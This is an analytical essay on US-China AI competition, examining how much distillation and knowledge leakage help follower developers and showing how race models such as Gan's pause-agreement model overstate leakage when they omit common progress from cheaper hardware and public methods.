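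The main difficulty would be finding the companies. Lambert points out that American academics and developers of open models also train on commercial models' outputs, and they don't face export controls. But few of them compete near the frontier, and Anthropic's defences target covert networks of accounts, so many of them may not have lost access. The third kind of company is even rarer. ByteDance might qualify if its 2023 ban was effective and it lost chips to the same extent as its rivals.

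### What the experts think distillation is worth

Until someone runs such a test, estimates of how distillation affects the lag are judgements. The best known is Saif Khan's estimate that China's lag could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times reports his estimate but not his reasoning.

What a doubling of the lag implies depends on how long it takes, and no date is given. If a follower gains from the leader at a constant rate and then loses access, its lag keeps growing. For a follower six months behind, a lag that doubles in one year means half its yearly progress came from the leader. If the doubling takes two years, a quarter did.

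The estimate can also be converted into a rough cost, because a company that can't afford a capability today can wait until it becomes cheap enough. If hardware and methods together make training 3.9 times cheaper each year, waiting three months cuts the cost by a factor of 1.4, and waiting six months by a factor of 2. If costs fall 7.8 times a year, as the 6× estimate for methods implies, the factors are 1.7 and 2.8. Khan puts the current lag at three to six months and says "almost" double, so his estimate implies an imitation effect from distillation of up to 1.4 to 2.8. The effect would be larger if the company's budget were growing, because the company would also have more to spend after waiting.

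Epoch AI argues that copying matters for competition only if it helps companies with little compute much more than those with a lot. Otherwise, a company with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage. Epoch AI estimates that distillation gives a several-fold saving, which is somewhat more than Khan's estimate implies, but this figure comes mostly from comparisons with training without a teacher.

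| Who | Judgement | Basis | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, in Hindustan Times | Lag could almost double without distillation | Not given | None stated |
| Epoch AI | Cuts the compute needed several-fold | Experiments and small commercial models | Doesn't sell models |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | Not a crucial factor, and hard to measure as a lag | Experience of training models, and Anthropic's February counts | Builds open models with synthetic data |
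| Anthropic | Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part" | Detected use of Claude | Competes with the companies it accuses |
| Zhang | Helps to narrow the gap, but not to overtake | ByteDance's own experience | Wants staff to do original work |

Lambert and Khan disagree less than they seem to. Lambert was responding to the February counts, which are several times smaller than the September ones, and he already thought Claude was a more valuable teacher model for agentic work than its earlier versions. His strongest reason for doubt, that a follower still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, remains valid.

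Anthropic has the best data on who uses Claude, but much less on what they gain from it. Its phrase "in significant part" could mean a quarter of a follower's progress or most of it. In another document, Anthropic says China is close because of both distillation and loopholes in export controls, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Anthropic also wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation, and would benefit commercially if its competitors lost a cheap source of training data.

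The accused companies have contributed little to this debate. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October accusations, and DeepSeek's statement to the referees of its R1 paper concerned OpenAI's reasoning examples, not Claude. In August, the Communist Party's theoretical magazine, *Qiushi*, responded to the American claims by defending distillation as a legitimate technique, according to AI Under Heaven. That defense addresses the charge of theft but not how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. A company could do far more to settle that question by releasing its models' scores with and without the outside data, but it would have to admit that it had used the data.

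## How race models come to overstate leakage

A race model is a set of equations for how fast a leader and a follower improve. Researchers use these models to estimate how a policy, such as tighter security or a pause in development, would change the gap between the two. Their estimates depend heavily on the leakage rate, which is the share of the gap that passes from leader to follower each year. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so modellers usually infer it from how well followers keep up. If they don't account for the progress a follower would have made anyway through cheaper hardware and public methods, the rate they infer is too high.

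### How published models represent catch-up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks whether two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The model covers a future period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field, 18 months later at full speed. In simplified form, the follower advances each month by

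*a* + δ*G*

where *a* is its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that closes each month because the leader's algorithms spread. The model has no separate term for progress that reaches both countries from elsewhere, so any such progress has to be part of *a* or δ*G*.

Gan didn't measure δ. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had suggested that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan chose *a* and δ to reproduce a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12. Catching up takes longer than the lag because less spreads from the leader as the gap closes. If *a* is constant, it takes

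ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) ÷ δ

months. In the full model, where the follower's research speeds up over time, δ comes out at 10.6% a month and leakage supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan says plainly that this share is implied by the model and not measured. It is also sensitive to the assumed lag. In the constant-speed version, with catch-up still taking 12 months, the share is 94% for a lag of four months and 58% for a lag of eight.

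Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asks when an early lead in AI becomes lasting economic dominance. Its equation for technology is

change in technology gap = φ + λₓΔ*x* + βΔ*z*

Here Δ*x* is the gap in technology, Δ*z* is the gap in how widely each side uses AI, φ is a temporary head start, and β is how much a side learns from using AI more widely. Progress common to both sides cancels out because the equation tracks only the difference between them. When λₓ is negative, the technology gap tends to close. At −0.14, for instance, it halves in about five years if nothing else affects it.

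But Sytsma uses λₓ for the follower's own efforts to catch up as well as for the spread of knowledge, so it isn't a leakage rate. The fastest rate of closure in the simulations, −0.30, comes from studies of how quickly companies' research loses value, which usually assume about 15% a year. Research can lose value because a rival copies it or because someone invents something better, so those studies don't isolate copying.

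Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, has the opposite limitation. It includes general progress, since spending on chips, hardware research and software research all adds to a single stock of effective compute. But it has no leader or follower, because a single planner makes all the investment decisions.

Leakage can also be deliberate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that shares some discoveries with a laggard in exchange for a promise not to pursue one kind of technology. An analyst who overstates leakage would probably overstate how much the leader has to offer, because the laggard could get part of it from public sources anyway.

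### What happens when common progress is left out

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Measured in powers of ten, a gap of 1 means that the leader has ten times as much as the follower. Let *r* be the yearly growth that each developer gets from its own investment, *g* the growth that cheaper hardware and public methods give both of them, and λ the leakage rate. Then

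leader's growth = *r*ₗ + *g*

follower's growth = *r*ᶠ + *g* + λ*G*

The gap changes by the difference between the two, *r*ₗ − *r*ᶠ − λ*G*. It stays constant when

λ = (*r*ₗ − *r*ᶠ) ÷ *G*

Common progress has dropped out. It makes old capabilities affordable to more developers, but it moves the leader forward just as fast.

Now suppose an analyst leaves *g* out of the follower's equation. The follower still grows as fast as the leader, so the analyst needs a larger leakage rate, λ′, to explain its growth:

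*r*ᶠ + λ′*G* = *r*ₗ + *g*

λ′ = λ + *g*/*G*

This is the same mistake as fitting a learning curve without the date, which credits experience with progress from other causes.

In an invented example, the leader's investment adds 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and the follower's adds 0.5, equivalent to multiplying spending by about 4 and 3.2. Common progress adds another 0.59 (about 3.9×), so the leader grows by 1.19 a year. The follower is 1 order of magnitude behind, which is about ten months at the leader's pace. The table shows what two analysts would conclude if one included common progress in the follower's equation and the other didn't.

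| | Common progress included | Common progress left out |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Share of the follower's growth due to leakage | 8% | 58% |
| Growth of the gap in a year without leakage | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| The same in months of the leader's progress | 1 | 7 |

The mistaken analyst overestimates the yearly gain from leakage by *g*, whatever the size of the gap. The analyst then divides that gain by the gap to get the leakage rate, so the rate is most inflated for close followers. It is too high by 0.59 when the gap is 1 and by 1.18 when the gap is 0.5.

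If security measures halved the leakage rate, both analysts would expect the gap to double eventually, so comparing their long-run predictions wouldn't reveal the mistake. But in the first year, the analyst who included common progress would expect the gap to grow by about two weeks' worth of the leader's progress, while the other would expect about three months' worth.

An analyst can make this mistake without writing a faulty equation. One way is to estimate how much progress a follower's budget can explain and call the rest leakage. Another is to treat the whole difference between the leader's cost and the follower's as the value of copying.

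Calculating λ from the difference in investment growth avoids the problem, but the result is imprecise. In the example, λ is 0.10 because the follower's spending grows 3.2× a year and the leader's 4×. If the follower's spending also grew 4×, λ would be zero, and if it grew only 2.5×, λ would be 0.20. Estimates of AI companies' spending are rarely good enough to distinguish these cases.

### Is Gan's leakage rate too high?

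Gan inferred δ from a judgement about what would happen if the leader stopped, which is a better basis than a steady gap. If the AI Futures Project allowed for public progress during the 12 months of catch-up, that progress is already included in *a*, and δ isn't necessarily too high. If the project didn't allow for it, the follower would catch up in less than 12 months, and leakage would account for less than 81% of its progress.

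The value of *a* gives some reason for doubt, because it implies that the follower's own research moves at 13% of the leader's pace when both have the same capability. In Gan's model the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a follower would need only 1.7% of the leader's compute to reach that pace. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach about 32% of the leader's pace. Interpolating between Gan's alternative cases suggests that leakage would then supply about 55% of the follower's initial progress, and that catching up would take eight to nine months. Progress from public methods would reduce both figures further.

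This is only a rough check because the model describes a future in which AI does much of the research, and a follower's share of compute might then be very different from today's. Gan also presents the inputs as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of what either country can do.

### The value of security and of a larger lead

Anthropic argues that America's main task in AI competition with China is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. That priority makes sense if leakage accounts for most of a follower's progress. In the invented example, though, ending all leakage for a year gains the leader only one month, so even modest downsides could outweigh the benefit.

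Suppose the security needed to stop leakage slows the leader by a tenth, from 1.19 to 1.07 a year, because its researchers can share less with one another. Without leakage the follower still grows by 1.09 a year, so the leader's advantage shrinks slightly. An analyst who left out common progress would have expected the follower to grow by only 0.5 and the gap to widen by 0.57, and so would have recommended a policy that helps the follower.

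Gan derives a simple formula for how much time a leader gains by reducing leakage. For a small percentage reduction,

extra catch-up time ≈ percentage reduction × (catch-up time − lag)

If catching up takes 12 months and the follower lags by six, reducing leakage by 10% gives the leader about 0.6 more months. If there were almost no leakage, the follower would need about as long as its lag to catch up, and further security would give the leader almost no extra time.

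Gan simulates the full model for a larger reduction and finds that halving δ adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time and lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 29% to 18%. About 4 points of the fall come directly from slower leakage, and about 7 come from the longer pause it allows the leader. These benefits depend on the high initial share of leakage. In the invented example, halving the true leakage rate of 0.10 adds only about a week to the time the follower would need to catch up with a leader that stopped, while halving the mistaken rate of 0.69 seems to add three months.

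Overstating leakage also makes a lead look less durable. If the leader makes a one-off investment that doubles its effective compute, the gap grows by 0.3, and leakage then erodes that increase. After three years, about three quarters of it remains if the leakage rate is 0.10, but only about an eighth if the rate is 0.69. If they believed the higher figure, a leader might decide that new research wasn't worth the money, and a follower might rely too much on waiting and copying.

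In Sytsma's model, a different convergence rate can even change whether the follower catches up at all. Suppose the gaps in technology and in use would both tend to close on their own. The lead still grows if

βρ > λₓλ_z

where ρ is how much better technology increases the use of AI, and λ_z is the rate at which the gap in use closes. (This assumes that hardware is plentiful and that investment adjusts quickly.) If βρ is 0.05 and λ_z is −0.2, a λₓ of −0.10 makes the right-hand side 0.02, so the leader pulls further and further ahead. A λₓ of −0.30 makes it 0.06, and the follower catches up. Both values of λₓ are within the range that Sytsma simulates, so it matters whether that range describes how fast a technology gap closes or how fast old research loses value.

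### What happens when the leader slows down

The Economist article in Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can't overtake it and slows down when it does. If the comparison is right, America could slow its own companies without losing its lead. *America First*, a newsletter post about slowing AI, suggests that America therefore might not need a treaty with China, but describes the argument as speculation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) lists slower Chinese progress as one benefit of regulating American companies, because China would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. It offers the option of setting America's risk limit by assuming that China doesn't regulate its own companies adequately. America could then relax the limit if China sped up.

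A follower that depends on leakage slows down when the leader does, but one that depends on its own spending and on public progress keeps going. An analyst who mistakes public progress for leakage can therefore wrongly predict that a slowdown by the leader will also slow the follower.

Suppose a rule halves the leader's growth in the invented example, from 1.19 to about 0.6 a year. The follower still grows by at least 1.09 a year and overtakes the leader after about 22 months. The analyst who left out common progress predicts that the leader will stay ahead, because they think the follower grows by only 0.5 a year without leakage. By that calculation, the gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.14 and stays there.

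If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after 10.5 months, but the mistaken analyst expects it to take 15. A government using that estimate to plan a one-year pause would think it had three months to spare, but the follower would overtake the leader before the pause ended.

The same difference affects whether a joint pause can work. In Gan's model, each country might secretly resume development, so the other needs enough time to notice and respond. With the payoffs and monitoring costs in the main example, the agreement holds only while a cheating follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. Compute keeps accumulating during the pause, so the catch-up time shrinks even though the visible gap doesn't change.

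| Share of follower's initial progress from leakage | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | Last month in which the agreement is sustainable |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0% | 6.0 months | Never |

The follower starts six months behind in every row, but the rows differ in how much of its progress would continue after it started cheating and had almost caught up. If the true share were 41% and negotiators planned for 81%, they would expect the agreement to last more than a year longer than it could. The exact number of months depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but a lower leakage share shortens the agreement for any payoffs of this kind.

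### When common progress comes from the leader

Subtracting all common progress can understate leakage, because some of that progress may have started with the leader. An article in Lawfare gives the example of Google, which developed the Transformer and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used the design to overtake Google. In a race model the Transformer would count as common progress, even though Google's research had made OpenAI's success possible.

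In the invented example, cheaper hardware supplies about 0.11 of the 0.59 of common progress, and better methods supply about 0.48. If all those methods came from the leader's publications, the follower would get 0.58 a year from the leader: 0.48 from the methods and 0.10 from leakage. Losing all of it for a year would widen the gap by about six months of the leader's progress, nearly as much as the seven months the mistaken analyst predicted.

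The analyst is still wrong about security. Better protection for secrets would gain the leader only one month, because followers could still read published papers. To gain the other five, the leader would have to stop publishing, and even then followers would keep what they had already learned.

The source of public methods matters more if the leader pauses, because a leader that stops all research also stops producing ideas to publish. The follower would then need 10.5 months to catch up if none of the new public methods had come from the leader, 13 if half had, and 18 if all had. If the leader only halves its speed, the follower would overtake it after about 40 months instead of 22 if all public methods came from the leader and arrived half as fast. The water-skier comparison is therefore more accurate than it appears from the leakage rate alone, though the follower still eventually overtakes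 the leader.

The leader's share of public methods is probably lower now than when Google published the Transformer, because the leading companies have become more secretive. Followers also contribute. *America First* points out that American companies have adopted several techniques that Chinese ones pioneered. If a leader uses a follower's published ideas, some of the leader's growth comes from the follower, which the equations above don't allow for.

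Leakage can also be understated when common progress helps the leader more than the follower, as methods that save more compute in larger training runs do. Writing *g*ₗ and *g*ᶠ for what each side gets, the leakage rate that keeps the gap constant is

λ = (*r*ₗ − *r*ᶠ + *g*ₗ − *g*ᶠ) ÷ *G*

If the follower gets 0.49 a year from common progress while the leader gets 0.59, the leakage rate is 0.20, but an analyst who assumes both get 0.59 would put it at 0.10. Published models make this error hard to correct. *GATE*, for example, treats algorithmic progress as a single quantity and lists as a limitation that it can't show how improvements vary with the amount of compute.

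### Theft of a finished model

A leakage rate describes a steady flow, but someone who steals a model's weights gets its capabilities all at once. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that such a theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Past trends provide almost no information about this risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025, so a leakage rate estimated from earlier data probably doesn't include any thefts.

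A lack of publicly known thefts doesn't mean the risk is small. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in its games about AI competition. This shows what the players thought a rival would try, but not how often a real attempt would succeed.

Even a small chance of theft can matter more than ordinary leakage. In the invented example, a 10% chance each year that theft erases the whole gap of 1 means an average loss of 0.10 a year, as much as all the steady leakage. Strong protection for weights could therefore be worthwhile even though stopping distillation and the spread of secrets gains the leader only a month.

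Overstating steady leakage can make theft look less harmful than it is. If the follower steals the leader's model and can build on it as if it had developed the model itself, the two start level and the leader has to rebuild its lead. With the correct leakage rate, the leader regains less than one month of its lead in the first year, because the follower grows almost as fast. With the overstated rate, the follower seems to have depended on leakage for its progress, so the leader appears to regain five months.

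A thief does less damage if it can run the stolen model but not improve it. It gains about ten months, because by then its own work would have produced a model as good. Race models that describe capability with a single number usually can't represent the difference between this thief and one that can also improve the stolen model.

### How to report a leakage rate

A leakage rate depends on its baseline, so the baseline should be stated. In the invented example, the leader supplies 0.10 a year if the baseline removes only non-public knowledge and model outputs, but as much as 0.58 if it also removes publications. The smaller figure is the relevant one for security decisions. Someone planning a pause also needs to know how much of the larger figure would disappear.

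Modellers should also give a range for the leakage rate and vary it together with common progress. The table shows four combinations of the two that fit the same follower, which is one unit behind, gains 0.5 a year from its own investment and grows by 1.19 in total.

| Common progress that reaches the follower | Leakage rate | Extra lag after a year without leakage | Time to catch up if the leader stops |
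|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.10 | 1 month | 10.5 months |
| 0.49 | 0.20 | 2 months | 11 months |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 4 months | 12 months |
| 0 | 0.69 | 7 months | 15 months |

Choosing common progress and the leakage rate separately can produce a modelled follower that doesn't match any real one. With common progress of 0.59 and a leakage rate of 0.69, this follower would grow by 1.78 a year and quickly close the gap instead of staying ten months behind.

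If the evidence supports only the top two rows, it would be fair to report that ending leakage for a year adds one to two months to the lag. The report should also state whether this calculation assumes the leader's progress is unchanged, because the security measures may slow the leader too. Weight theft needs a separate probability estimate and an assumption about whether the thief could improve the stolen model.
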